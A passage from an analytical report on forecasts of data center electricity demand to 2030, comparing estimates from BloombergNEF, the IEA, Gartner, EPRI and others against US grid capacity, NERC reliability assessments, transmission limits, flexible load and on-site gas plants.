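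BloombergNEF's base case for data center demand in 2030 is equivalent to about 12% of US electricity, according to 卜's *AI数据中心电力需求激增，美国2035年或消耗全国20%用电量*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. That share is near the middle of EPRI's range.

### World forecasts from the IEA and Gartner

In its latest annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the IEA expects the world's data centers to use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, about double what they use now (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). This figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the direction of governments' existing policies (Euronews 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). The IEA also counted 93 large "AI factories", or data centers designed for AI, with a projected total capacity of around 50 GW (Morales 2026, *AI data center power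 demand will double by 2030*).

Other IEA publications allow a rough estimate for the US alone. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that US demand will grow by nearly 2% a year, with data centers responsible for about half of the growth. On a base of about 4,400 TWh, that is roughly 225 TWh of extra data center demand over five years. The 2025 forecast in the IEA's *Energy supply for AI* was similar, with US data centers getting over 130 TWh more from gas and 110 TWh more from renewables by 2030. These are by far the lowest forecasts here, as even the older 451 Research forecast has US data centers adding 362 TWh.

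In June 2026, Gartner warned that grid supply "will be insufficient" and forecast that data centers worldwide would use over 1,200 TWh in 2030, with a power demand of 290 GW. The 290 GW figure refers to peak capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) explains, so it is much higher than the average of 137 GW that 1,200 TWh implies.

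Gartner's press release has no estimate of how much power grids will be able to supply, so readers can't use its numbers to check the claim of a shortfall. The forecast that data centers will consume 1,200 TWh is also in tension with the forecast that supply will fall short, since data centers can't consume electricity that nobody generates. Gartner may mean that on-site plants will make up the difference, or that only some regions will run short. Either would be reasonable, but neither is a forecast that US growth will stop in 2030.

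### Comparing the forecasts

The table also converts terawatt-hours to average gigawatts. For EPRI's percentages, it assumes that the United States generates about 4,800 TWh in 2030, based on 4,400 TWh in 2026 and growth of about 2% a year. The figures for Howden and the total load for McKinsey are reconstructions.

| Forecast | Method | What it counts | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
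| Howden, November 2026 | Past trend | US capacity or peak demand | 80 GW | 190 GW | 19% |
| 451 Research, April 2026 (S&P Global) | Market tracking | US grid power, including cooling | 64.4 GW | 183.2 GW | 23% |
| 451 Research, probably 2025 (S&P Global) | Market tracking | US energy use | 366 TWh (average 42 GW) | 728 TWh (average 83 GW) | 15% |
| BloombergNEF base case, July 2026 | Project list | US installed capacity | 47 GW | 118 GW | 20% |
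| McKinsey, 2026 | Announced projects, secured grid connections and spending plans | US IT load | 37 GW | 121 GW (total load about 173 GW) | 27% |
| EPRI, 2026 (Wilson and colleagues) | State-level project data | Share of US electricity | 4–5% | 9–17% (average 49–93 GW) | about 17–33% |
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | Server shipments | Share of US electricity | 4.4% (in 2023) | up to 12% (in 2028) | – |
| IEA, November 2026 (Kitson) | Policy scenario | World energy use | 485 TWh (average 55 GW) | about 1,000 TWh (average 114 GW) | 16% |
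| Gartner, June 2026 | Server types | World energy use and peak capacity | 447 TWh (average 51 GW); peak 104 GW | over 1,200 TWh (average 137 GW); peak 290 GW | 22–23% |

The gigawatt figures in different rows often measure different things. Installed capacity is what data centers could draw if all their equipment ran at once. Their peak demand is usually lower, and their average demand is lower still, because some servers are idle and new buildings take time to fill. Average demand is about half of peak capacity in Gartner's figures and about 71% of the power supplied in the older 451 Research figures. So 118 GW of capacity could mean average demand of 58 to 84 GW.

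The same two ratios convert Howden's 190 GW into 820 to 1,180 TWh a year, or 17% to 25% of US electricity, which is at or above the top of EPRI's range.

Forecasters disagree about current demand. Data centers take 4% to 5% of US electricity today according to EPRI, but 366 TWh would be more than 8%. 451 Research's low-end estimates for North America and Europe in 2025 add up to 531 TWh, more than the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for the entire world. Part of the difference is crypto mining, which 451 Research includes. The capacity figures conflict too. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* says the world could have 200 GW of data centers by 2030, only slightly more than 451 Research expects the US grid alone to supply.

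Howden's implied demand for 2030 is close to BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035. The difference comes from the starting point, since Howden has about 80 GW in 2025 and BloombergNEF has 47 GW. BloombergNEF expects slightly faster growth than Howden until 2030, at 20% a year, and then about 10% a year.

Growth rates are easier to compare than levels, because a forecaster that overcounts demand in 2025 will usually overcount it in 2030 too. The US forecasts in the table put growth at 20% a year or more, except for the older 451 Research forecast and the low end of EPRI's range. Howden's assumption that demand will keep growing by 19% a year is therefore ordinary. However, none of these forecasters uses Howden's 5% limit on data centers' share of the grid.

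### Why forecasts keep going up

Forecasters could be expecting too much demand, since the queue is inflated. But nearly all of their recent revisions have been upward, many of them by a large amount, which suggests that they could be expecting too little.

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BloombergNEF, US capacity in 2035 | 106 GW (December 2025) | 194 GW (July 2026) | +83% |
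| BloombergNEF, US capacity in 2030 | about 78 GW (December 2025) | 118 GW (July 2026) | +52% |
| 451 Research, US grid power in 2030 (S&P Global) | 117.1 GW (June 2025) | 183.2 GW (April 2026) | +56% |
| Gartner, world energy use in 2030 | 980 TWh (November 2025) | over 1,200 TWh (June 2026) | at least +22% |
| IEA, world energy use in 2030 (Kitson) | 945 TWh (April 2025) | about 1,000 TWh (November 2026) | about +6% |

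BloombergNEF's 2035 forecast has gone up about 2.5 times in 15 months, including a 36% increase in December 2025, according to James (2026) in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Even after the December increase, it was lower than forecasts from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and several others, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). Carter, King and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group modelled demand growing 30% faster through 2030 than the firm had previously considered, in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*. The whole increase in Gartner's forecast came from its expectations about the future, since its estimate for 2025 hardly changed, at 448 TWh in Gartner (2025) and 447 TWh seven months later.

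If forecasters made good use of what they knew, they would revise their forecasts down about as often as up. A long run of upward revisions suggests that they have been too slow to adjust and that the next revision may well be upward too.

But these revisions are not independent evidence, because several forecasters respond to the same announcements. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025) attributes BloombergNEF's December increase mainly to a wave of new early-stage projects. Such projects are the least likely to be built. If announcements are inflated in the same way as connection requests, the forecasts could rise faster than actual demand.

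Results from 2025 are better evidence because they concern data centers that already exist. Installed capacity exceeded BloombergNEF's forecast by 16%, and grid power exceeded 451 Research's by 11%, even though 451 Research made its forecast halfway through the year. The IEA was more accurate, as world electricity use by data centers grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projections. That may be why it has changed its 2030 figure so little. But the IEA forecasts energy use, while the other two forecast capacity or power supply. A new data center adds to capacity when it opens but uses much less electricity before its servers are installed than after. The capacity forecasts could therefore have been too low even though the IEA's energy forecast was about right.

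### Forecasts that already include a power shortage

Several of these forecasters have already lowered their demand figures to allow for limited supply, so subtracting what the grid can supply from those figures would not correctly measure a shortage. The IEA says that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing have made faster growth before 2030 less likely. McKinsey's middle scenario includes moderate bottlenecks, and BloombergNEF's base case includes energy constraints.

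BloombergNEF's chip scenario is 42 GW above its base case in 2030, which would put US data center demand at about 160 GW instead of 118 GW. BloombergNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints and says the true shortfall is larger because the chip scenario covers only AI servers. This is probably the closest published figure to a direct estimate of a power shortage for AI, though the gap would shrink if chip sales fell short of expectations.

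Even with that shortage included, BloombergNEF expects US data center capacity to grow two and a half times between 2025 and 2030, adding about 14 GW a year. That may be slower than chip makers would like, but it is far from the halt Howden warns of.

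## Estimates of the power the US grid can supply

Howden's figure of 2% a year is for growth in total grid capacity, not in the capacity left over for new data centers when supply is tightest. Estimates of that leftover capacity are in the tens of gigawatts nationally, but much of it is far from where developers most want to build.

### Why a third of capacity doesn't count at the peak

Grid planners discount the capacity of each type of power plant according to how much it is likely to produce when demand is highest. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the continental United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) gives the installed and discounted capacity for that whole area in 2025.

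| Type of plant | Installed capacity | Expected at peak demand | Share that counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 118 GW | 105 GW | 89% |
| Gas and oil | 610 GW | 509 GW | 83% |
| Hydro, including pumped storage | 184 GW | 134 GW | 73% |
| Coal | 231 GW | 167 GW | 72% |
| Batteries and hybrid plants | 54 GW | 32 GW | 59% |
| Solar | 189 GW | 75 GW | 40% |
| Wind | 199 GW | 37 GW | 19% |
| All types, including others | 1,598 GW | 1,070 GW | 67% |

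The 40% figure for solar is too high for winter, when demand often peaks before sunrise. Solar panels and batteries help a lot at the summer peak, but NERC's Mark Olson told reporters on a call covered by Utility Dive that "the capability of resources in the winter is very different". A battery can also run at full power for only a few hours before it needs recharging, which is a problem in a cold spell that lasts for days.

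Coal and gas plants have also become less dependable. *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the energy lost to plants being unavailable rose in 2025 by 39.8 TWh for coal and 19.1 TWh for gas. Together, these increases are equivalent to losing 6.7 GW of plants for the whole year, though some of the breakdowns will have come in mild months when the grid had power to spare.

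### A surplus of about 70 GW

Levitt and Giuffre of S&P Global estimated that the whole country would have about 70 GW of spare generating capacity in the most constrained hours. They expected the surplus to stay near that level for the next few years, after allowing for planned plants, retirements and growth in demand from everyone except data centers. The surplus is far larger in ordinary hours. Coal plants and the more efficient type of gas plant have run at only 50% to 55% of their capacity over the past decade.

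Levitt and Giuffre compare the 70 GW with about 85 GW of data center requests expected by 2030. They estimate that serving those data centers would take about 100 GW of capacity, because a grid needs more capacity than demand to cover breakdowns and extreme weather. That leaves a gap of 30 GW. This calculation treats the surplus as if it were all in the right places, but a disproportionate share of the planned data centers are in regions with little to spare.

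The same ratio gives a rough test of Howden's projection. If 100 GW of capacity supports 85 GW of data centers, a 70 GW surplus supports about 60 GW. Howden's growth rate implies about 110 GW of new demand by 2030, so with perfect delivery the grid could supply more than half of the growth. Data centers would need about 50 GW from elsewhere, or 27% of their total power instead of 58%. With 451 Research's newer forecast of 119 GW of growth, they would need about 60 GW from elsewhere. Both forecasts leave a shortage, but it is about twice as large under Howden's 5% limit as under this estimate of spare supply.

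Levitt and Giuffre probably wrote in the second half of 2025, and requests have grown since. According to the Wood Mackenzie research in Energy Connects, utilities have signed construction or supply deals for 183 GW of data center projects, and developers of another 600 GW are still looking for power. But Wood Mackenzie expects all US data centers, including existing ones, to reach only 110 GW by 2030, so it must expect fewer than half of the signed projects to be running by then.

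The surplus could also turn out larger. Since the start of 2023, owners have delayed or dropped plans to close 37 GW of coal capacity, a third of the closures they had announced, in some cases by planning to convert the plants to gas. Levitt and Giuffre also expect 55 to 65 GW of new gas plants to join the grid between 2025 and 2030, about double what they expected before the data center boom. Many of these will open late in the period because of the wait for large turbines. They expect supply to be tightest through 2028 and 2029, then begin to catch up. If they are right, the pressure will start to ease around 2030, the date TechRadar gives.

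### Recent additions compared with Howden's 2%

Developers added 53 GW of capacity to the US grid in 2025 and plan to add 86 GW in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Few plants closed in 2025. Coal capacity fell by 4.4 GW and oil capacity by 0.6 GW, while gas capacity grew by 5.7 GW, according to EIA data reported by Electrek (2026). On a base of 1,250 to 1,300 GW, net growth was nearly 4%, about twice Howden's average growth rate.

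The 86 GW planned for 2026 would add nearly 7% to US generating capacity, but developers rarely finish everything on time. In mid-2025, EIA data showed 64 GW planned for that year, and developers completed 83% of it. The same completion rate in 2026 would add about 71 GW, well above the previous record of 58 GW, set in 2002. *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) reviews the list of plants that opened in the first half of the year. There were 368, including 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil fuel plants, according to Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026*. Those three types total 22.4 GW, about a quarter of the year's plan. Developers tend to finish many projects in December, but the full 86 GW looks unlikely.

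Most of the new capacity is also of types that planners discount heavily. Solar makes up 43.4 GW of the 2026 plan, up from 27.2 GW built in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Solar, storage to lead record 86 GW of US capacity in 2026* (2026). Batteries make up another 28% of the plan and wind 14%. Based on the percentages in the table above, the 86 GW would supply about 39 GW at peak demand. The 58 GW that developers added in 2002 was nearly all gas and would supply about 48 GW on the same basis, so 2026 may set a record for installed capacity but not for dependable supply.

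Still, 39 GW is large compared with the growth in data centers, which is about 14 GW a year in BloombergNEF's main forecast and 24 GW a year in 451 Research's. After setting aside reserves, it could support about 33 GW of new demand. If solar supplies nothing, as on a dark winter morning, that drops to about 19 GW. Plant retirements and growth in other customers' demand would take some of this, but by these estimates a good year of construction roughly keeps pace with data centers.

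NERC found that the capacity available at peak demand across North America rose by only 4.4 GW, or 0.4%, between its 2024 and 2025 assessments. Batteries, wind and solar added 23 GW, but fossil fuel plants lost 21 GW as old units closed or planners lowered their ratings. Howden's 2% therefore overstates the growth in dependable supply that year, though it understates the growth in installed capacity.

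NERC's next summer assessment was much better. Utility Dive reported that it counted 58 GW of added summer capacity, against a summer peak of about 865 GW. Retirements may not have been deducted from the 58 GW, so it is hard to compare with the 4.4 GW, but it suggests the earlier weak result was not the start of a trend.

Developers cancel few of the projects they have reported to the EIA in any one year. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), written for the Environmental Defense Fund, reports that in 2025 developers cancelled 2.9% of the fossil capacity planned at the start of the year and 4.7% of the 282 GW of planned clean capacity. However, clean power cancellations have been rising since 2022. About half of the planned clean capacity is in Texas, California and Arizona, where it does little to supply Virginia or Ohio.

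### NERC's forecast and its critics

NERC's long-term assessment is the most detailed public account of where supply could fall short. It found that 13 of the 23 areas it covers face difficulties meeting demand in the next ten years. Utilities and grid operators told NERC they expect summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW over the decade, 69% more than they forecast a year earlier, mostly because of data centers. The most certain new plants would add only about 60 GW after subtracting retirements.

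NERC forecasts that the Midwestern grid MISO will enter its "High Risk" category in 2028, followed by PJM, Texas and the Northwest in 2029. An area qualifies if its customers can expect more than 2.4 hours of shortfall a year, or if more than 0.002% of their electricity demand goes unmet. A High Risk grid may therefore still have enough power more than 99.9% of the time. That is far below the standard Americans expect, and utilities would probably refuse new customers before accepting it, so a High Risk forecast is likely to mean delayed connections rather than blackouts.

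NERC's cautious list of future plants includes those that had signed connection agreements or were under construction as of July 2025, but leaves out most plants in the new fast-track programs. In MISO alone, the fast-track plants could provide more than 20 GW in the summer of 2030, which NERC says would eliminate the region's reserve shortfall.

Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, argue that this caution is one-sided. NERC counts a data center once its developer has made enough commitments for the grid operator to begin planning studies, but counts a power plant only after the studies are over and the owner has signed. They took plants at earlier stages from Berkeley Lab's records and applied each region's historical dropout rate. Up to 85% of projects that enter the queue never connect, but the plants likely to connect were still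 enough to remove most of the shortfalls for 2030. They add that NERC counts only imports under firm contract, although regions import much more in emergencies. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, MISO imported over 13 GW and passed 5 GW of that to its neighbor.

Their criticism of the demand forecast is weaker. They suggest that a chip shortage would limit US data center growth to about 65 GW by 2030, compared with about 90 GW in utilities' forecasts. But the 65 GW figure comes from a bank's May 2024 estimate, and chip-based forecasts have risen a lot since then.

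The four environmental groups that commissioned the review have an interest in showing that the country doesn't need to keep coal plants open. NERC's own record also gives reason to doubt the review's conclusion. Capacity at the 2025 peak was 34 GW below what utilities had projected a year earlier, because new plants were late and old ones closed unexpectedly, and it had fallen short the year before as well. Solar was 26 GW below its projection, while batteries were 9 GW above theirs. The argument about signed agreements is sound, but even a list of plants that looks too short may include more capacity than will be available in a given year.

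So far the warnings have not come true on a large scale. NERC saw no high-risk regions in the summer of 2026. Analysts quoted in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) regard this as a reprieve before data center demand catches up around 2030. Supply has improved again for the following winter. The remaining concern is whether gas pipelines and power lines can cope with extreme weather in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England, according to *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026).

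### PJM and Texas

A reserve margin is the percentage by which expected supply exceeds peak demand. Each region has a target margin meant to keep shortfalls rare. NERC's figures differ sharply between the two regions with the most data center development.

| Summer reserve margin | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PJM, expected | 29.7% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 13.9% |
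| PJM, target | 18.6% | 20.1% | 21.9% | 23.9% | 26.3% |
| ERCOT (Texas), expected | 28.2% | 30.5% | 31.8% | 30.8% | 29.9% |
| ERCOT (Texas), target | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |

PJM falls below its target in 2029 and is 12.4 percentage points short by 2030. Its peak demand is expected to rise from about 154 GW to 210 GW in 2035, so the 2030 shortfall is between 19 and 26 GW. Neighboring grids can't fill the gap because their links to PJM can carry less than 2% of PJM's generating capacity.

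PJM's updated projections include more plants, which would add about 16.5 GW of summer capacity and nearly close the gap if all of it came online by 2030. But the same plants would provide only 7.5 GW in winter, and PJM's risk of a shortage is highest on winter mornings and evenings, when equipment freezes and gas runs short.

Utilities in PJM have committed to serve 78 GW of large loads, compared with 36 GW of dependable capacity in the pipeline as of April, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit* (2026). *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would have shortfalls on more than 13 days a year if data center growth continues. PJM plans for one such day in ten years. The worst case is the most alarming forecast for any region, but it assumes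 that PJM keeps connecting customers it can't serve. PJM is already preparing to avoid that with rules for cutting data centers' power, an emergency purchase of new capacity and faster connections for power plants, according to *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026).

Texas looks comfortable in the table because of a change in how NERC counts demand. Senate Bill 6, a state law of June 2025, lets ERCOT order large new customers to cut their use in an emergency, so NERC subtracts those customers' demand (13.3 GW in 2026 and 53.1 GW in 2030) before calculating the margin. Without the subtraction, the 2026 margin would fall from 28% to about 10%, which is below target. The 2030 margin implies that Texas will have less capacity than total peak demand and will rely on data centers and factories switching off to make up the difference.

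Even with those cuts, NERC rates Texas as High Risk from 2029. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* that the consulting firm Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the large loads now seeking connection in ERCOT to lack matching generation by 2030. Some of those loads are speculative and won't need any generation.

Low wholesale power prices are part of the problem in Texas. Power there has sold for $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, but developers of a new gas plant need $78 to $100, according to Wood Mackenzie. Prices high enough to attract new gas plants would raise every Texan's bill. ERCOT also has no equivalent of PJM's new market, in which large customers must sign long contracts with new power plants to get a guaranteed supply.

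### Power lines and the ten-year wait

Even a region with enough power plants may lack the transmission lines to supply a new site. According to Wood Mackenzie, the United States has built an average of 560 miles of high-voltage transmission lines a year since 2020, compared with more than 1,300 a year in the 2010s. In the extreme case, data center companies that want a guaranteed supply on the scale they are planning may have to wait up to ten years for new lines and power plants. JLL reports an average wait of four years.

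Grid operators have begun to spend heavily. ERCOT plans to invest $33 billion in long-distance lines, MISO could spend over $20 billion on top of $10 billion already in progress, and PJM approved $11.8 billion in February 2026. But such projects generally take five to ten years. Texas hopes to have its new lines running by 2030 or 2031, and most lines approved elsewhere in 2026 will open too late to make a difference in 2030.

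According to NERC, planned transmission for the next ten years has risen by 45% in a year, to 41,000 miles, but construction has not yet increased much. At least 390 of nearly 900 projects are behind schedule. Only 38 of the projects would connect neighboring areas, so eastern data centers will mostly be unable to use the large reserves that NERC expects in California and the Southwest in 2030.

### Flexible load

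Grids are built to meet peak demand, which lasts a small number of hours. A customer that cuts its use in those hours, known as a flexible load, can take power the rest of the time without requiring new power plants. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated how much new demand grids could meet this way.

The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that together cover about 95% of the national peak. It assumed that each area could meet demand only up to its past summer and winter peaks. It then added a constant new load and calculated how much that load would have to drop to keep total demand under those peaks.

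| Share of yearly energy the new load gives up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours. If the cuts are spread over 85 hours, they average about a quarter of the load. Howden's entire 110 GW of growth falls between the second and third rows. On paper, data centers that gave up less than 1% of their energy could grow at Howden's rate through 2030 using existing power plants.

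The Duke calculation treats each area as if power could flow freely within it, but a gigawatt-scale campus can overload the nearest substation even when the region has plenty of power. Reducing demand at the regional peak won't necessarily relieve that substation. The method also assumes that plants are available whenever demand is below the old peak, although owners take many of them offline for maintenance in spring and autumn. The Duke figures are best read as an upper limit on what flexibility can do without new lines.

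It is less clear whether data centers would accept the terms. Wood Mackenzie says their contracts with customers often allow less than an hour of downtime a year, and it thinks few operators will accept interruptions outside emergencies. Nearly every site has diesel generators, so it could cut its grid use without downtime, but air pollution permits limit how long the generators can run. A regional storm would also hit many data centers at once, when fuel trucks were hardest to find. If many companies sign up for interruptible power, the grid will run short more often and each company will have to cut its use more.

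Operators can also delay computing work or move it to another region. Levitt and Giuffre say that few technology companies apart from Google have made this work with utilities on a large scale. They doubt that operators will do it in response to market prices alone, because interruptions are so expensive.

Poorly coordinated cuts in data center demand can also cause problems for the grid. In 2024, 60 data centers in Virginia switched to backup power simultaneously after a minor disturbance, and NERC recorded a sudden loss of about 1,500 MW of demand in such an event on the eastern grid. ERCOT is drafting rules to stop data centers from disconnecting so readily, but projects near completion may need new electrical equipment to comply.

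In Texas, power cuts to data centers are no longer voluntary. According to Brooks and colleagues, ERCOT's cuts reduce its forecast growth in peak demand by 84%. A data center can connect sooner than the supply would otherwise allow, but its owner bears the risk of losing power.

### Rules for connecting large loads

States and utilities have traditionally decided how customers connect to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting loads of more than 20 MW to the transmission system. FERC has since issued a decision on data center connections and approved an interruptible service for large customers in SPP, the Great Plains grid. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* covers both. FERC has very little authority over ERCOT, the Texas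 grid operator, so Texas will mostly follow its own rules.

Regional rules already differ. Texas treats data centers as "non-critical" and can interrupt them before almost anyone else, even if they have paid for a new power plant on the grid. In PJM, customers that contract for new capacity get the same guaranteed supply as households. MISO and SPP offer a faster connection to customers that provide their own power plant and accept interruptions. In PJM and SPP, the grid may have first claim on a data center's plant during a shortage, so the data center would have to cut its use while its plant supplied others. One large data center company told Wood Mackenzie that this makes the arrangement unworkable, and the rules may change.

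BloombergNEF reviewed connection policies in 17 markets in November 2026 and concluded that most are too new to judge whether they speed up connections. Requiring developers to show that a project is ready is simple and places little burden on serious applicants, but there is minimal evidence that it shortens the wait. Requiring money up front has a better record. BloombergNEF's example is AEP Ohio, where it puts the remaining queue at 13 GW. McKinsey gives a lower figure of 5.64 GW, probably because it counts only customers that went on to make firm commitments.

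A shorter queue saves utilities from studying projects that would never have opened, but it doesn't add power plants or lines. Rules that make customers bring new generation can both shorten the queue and add power plants, and BloombergNEF expects them to speed up access. Texas is instead trying a joint study of all its large proposals, called Batch Zero. The study will have to rely on assumptions about where new power plants will open, and BloombergNEF has yet to see evidence that it helps.

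## Power plants built by data centers themselves

To stay within Howden's 5% share of the grid, data centers would need roughly 110 GW of on-site power by 2030. Developers have announced more than that, but by October 2026 they had only about 5 GW running. Forecasters who allow for permits, equipment and fuel expect 20 to 30 GW by 2030.

A plant that serves a single site also needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, so its capacity must exceed the site's demand. The energy data company Enverus expects 31.6 GW of generators to serve 25.5 GW of demand at new industrial sites, or 1.24 GW of generators for each gigawatt of demand (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). At that ratio, 110 GW of demand would take about 136 GW of generators.

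### Announced projects

*Bypassing the Grid*, by the research firm Cleanview, which follows US power and data center projects, lists 46 data centers whose developers plan to generate their own power. The data centers have a combined capacity of 56 GW, and developers announced about 90% of it in 2025. Cleanview looked for permits and equipment orders instead of relying on press releases, and found specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the projects.

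Thomas (2026), the founder of Cleanview, reports in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that announced on-site capacity grew from about 90 GW in June to over 100 GW in October. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives a total of over 115 GW, including 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW in operation. The term "off-grid" is loose here, since some of these sites will connect to the grid later.

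Other counts are higher. RaboResearch, the research arm of the Dutch bank Rabobank, cites more than 130 GW of proposed power sources beside US data centers (*The sprint*, 2026). The non-profit Global Energy Monitor counts 189 GW of gas plants (Martos, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, 2026). BloombergNEF counted about 114 GW worldwide in March (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026) and 181 GW by November, including 165 GW in the United States (EconoTimes, *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, 2026).

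| Count | Date | What it covers | Total | Under construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanview | First report | US data centers planning on-site power | 56 GW | – |
| BloombergNEF (Bloomberg Government) | March 2026 | On-site gas plants worldwide | 114 GW | 7.5 GW |
| RaboResearch | May 2026 | US on-site power of all kinds | over 130 GW | – |
| Global Energy Monitor (Martos) | Mid-2026 | US gas plants built mainly for data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW |
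| Cleanview (Newsroom America) | October 2026 | US on-site gas plants | over 115 GW | 15.8 GW |
| BloombergNEF (EconoTimes) | November 2026 | US on-site gas plants | 165 GW | – |

The estimates differ partly because of their definitions. Cleanview's 56 GW refers to the size of the data centers, while most of the other figures measure generators. RaboResearch includes about 22 GW of solar and wind projects. Global Energy Monitor includes any plant whose main customer is a data center, so a utility's plant can count even if its power travels over public lines.

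Trackers also disagree about when a proposal is firm enough to list, which can change both the total and the growth rate they report. Global Energy Monitor lists 378 GW of US gas plants in development for all customers, up 50% in six months. S&P Global counted only 156.9 GW of planned fossil fuel plants in the second quarter, up 1% from the first.

Many of the listed projects still lack basic details. In July, BloombergNEF could find a target opening date for only 56% of the 124 GW it then counted. More than half of the projects on Global Energy Monitor's list have no named engine or turbine manufacturer. Even projects with dates may open too late to ease the shortages Howden projects. The 97 GW that Cleanview counted in August includes plants due to open "into the early 2030s", according to New Vision's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026).

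Figures for plants under construction are more useful, and the two latest nearly agree, but growth is still hard to measure. Thomas writes that capacity under construction has roughly quadrupled since June, which implies only about 4 GW in June, although BloombergNEF had already found 7.5 GW in March, with nearly all of its projects in the United States. Part of the increase since June probably comes from better tracking, because Cleanview rebuilt its database during that time to record every generating unit.

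### Forecasts of what will run by 2030

Enverus expects on-site power to serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand between 2026 and 2030, or about 36% of the data center capacity added. At Enverus's ratio of generating capacity to demand, that requires about 28 GW of generators. RaboResearch reports that S&P Global expects 22 to 32 GW of on-site generation by 2030, after considering permits, equipment orders, fuel contracts and realistic construction schedules. That is about a quarter of new data center capacity. Goldman Sachs expects on-site power to meet a quarter to a third of new demand.

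The forecasts are closer in gigawatts than in percentages because the forecasters expect different amounts of data center growth. Enverus's forecast of 36% implies about 62 GW of new data centers, while S&P Global's forecast of a quarter implies roughly 90 to 130 GW, so a higher percentage doesn't mean more power plants.

BloombergNEF instead estimates how much on-site power its demand forecast requires. It estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. If that rate doesn't increase, data centers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to reach the demand in its base case. The same calculation gives about 21 GW for 2030, because BloombergNEF expects demand to grow by 71 GW in five years and the grid would connect 50 GW of that. The other forecasts suggest that developers can build about that much.

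Past completion rates give a rough idea of how much of the proposed capacity will be built. Around 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation, according to a remark by Thomas in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power*. At that rate, Cleanview's 115 GW would yield about 35 GW of generators, and BloombergNEF's 165 GW would yield about 50 GW. Neither figure comes with a date, and some of those plants would open after 2030. The research firm Rystad Energy is a little more optimistic about the share, but over a longer period. In its *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026), it expects over half of the power projects announced for data centers worldwide not to materialize by 2035.

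The 2030 forecasts of on-site capacity seem more likely to be too low than too high. The plants Cleanview lists as operating or under construction total 20.7 GW, nearly three-quarters of the generators that Enverus's forecast requires, with four years left. Developers can still order gas engines in 2028 and have them running by 2030. But even twice Enverus's forecast would be only about 40% of the 136 GW that Howden's projection implies.

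If data centers can also use the grid's spare capacity, the gap shrinks to about 50 GW. The capacity Enverus forecasts would cover a little under half of that gap, and twice as much would cover nearly all of it.

### A survey by a company that sells generators

Some headlines about data centers leaving the grid are based on a survey by Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells for on-site power. In November 2025, Bloom surveyed 152 decision-makers at technology companies, data center developers, utilities and other firms. Sustainability Online's *A third of US data centres could be off-grid by 2030* reports that a third expected fully on-site power by 2030, compared with just over 10% in a report six months earlier.

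Bloom profits if developers believe that their competitors are moving to on-site power. The respondents were also giving expectations, not ordering equipment, and expectations can triple in six months, much faster than generating capacity can grow. The result can't be converted directly to gigawatts either, because a small data center and a 1 GW campus could each account for one answer. Even if a third of Howden's projected 190 GW in 2030 ran entirely on its own power, that would be about 63 GW, well short of 110 GW.

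### Gas turbines and engines

More than 80% of the proposed capacity in RaboResearch's count would run on gas. In a gas turbine, burning gas spins a set of blades connected to a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel. Reciprocating engines use pistons, like car engines, and are much smaller than most turbines.

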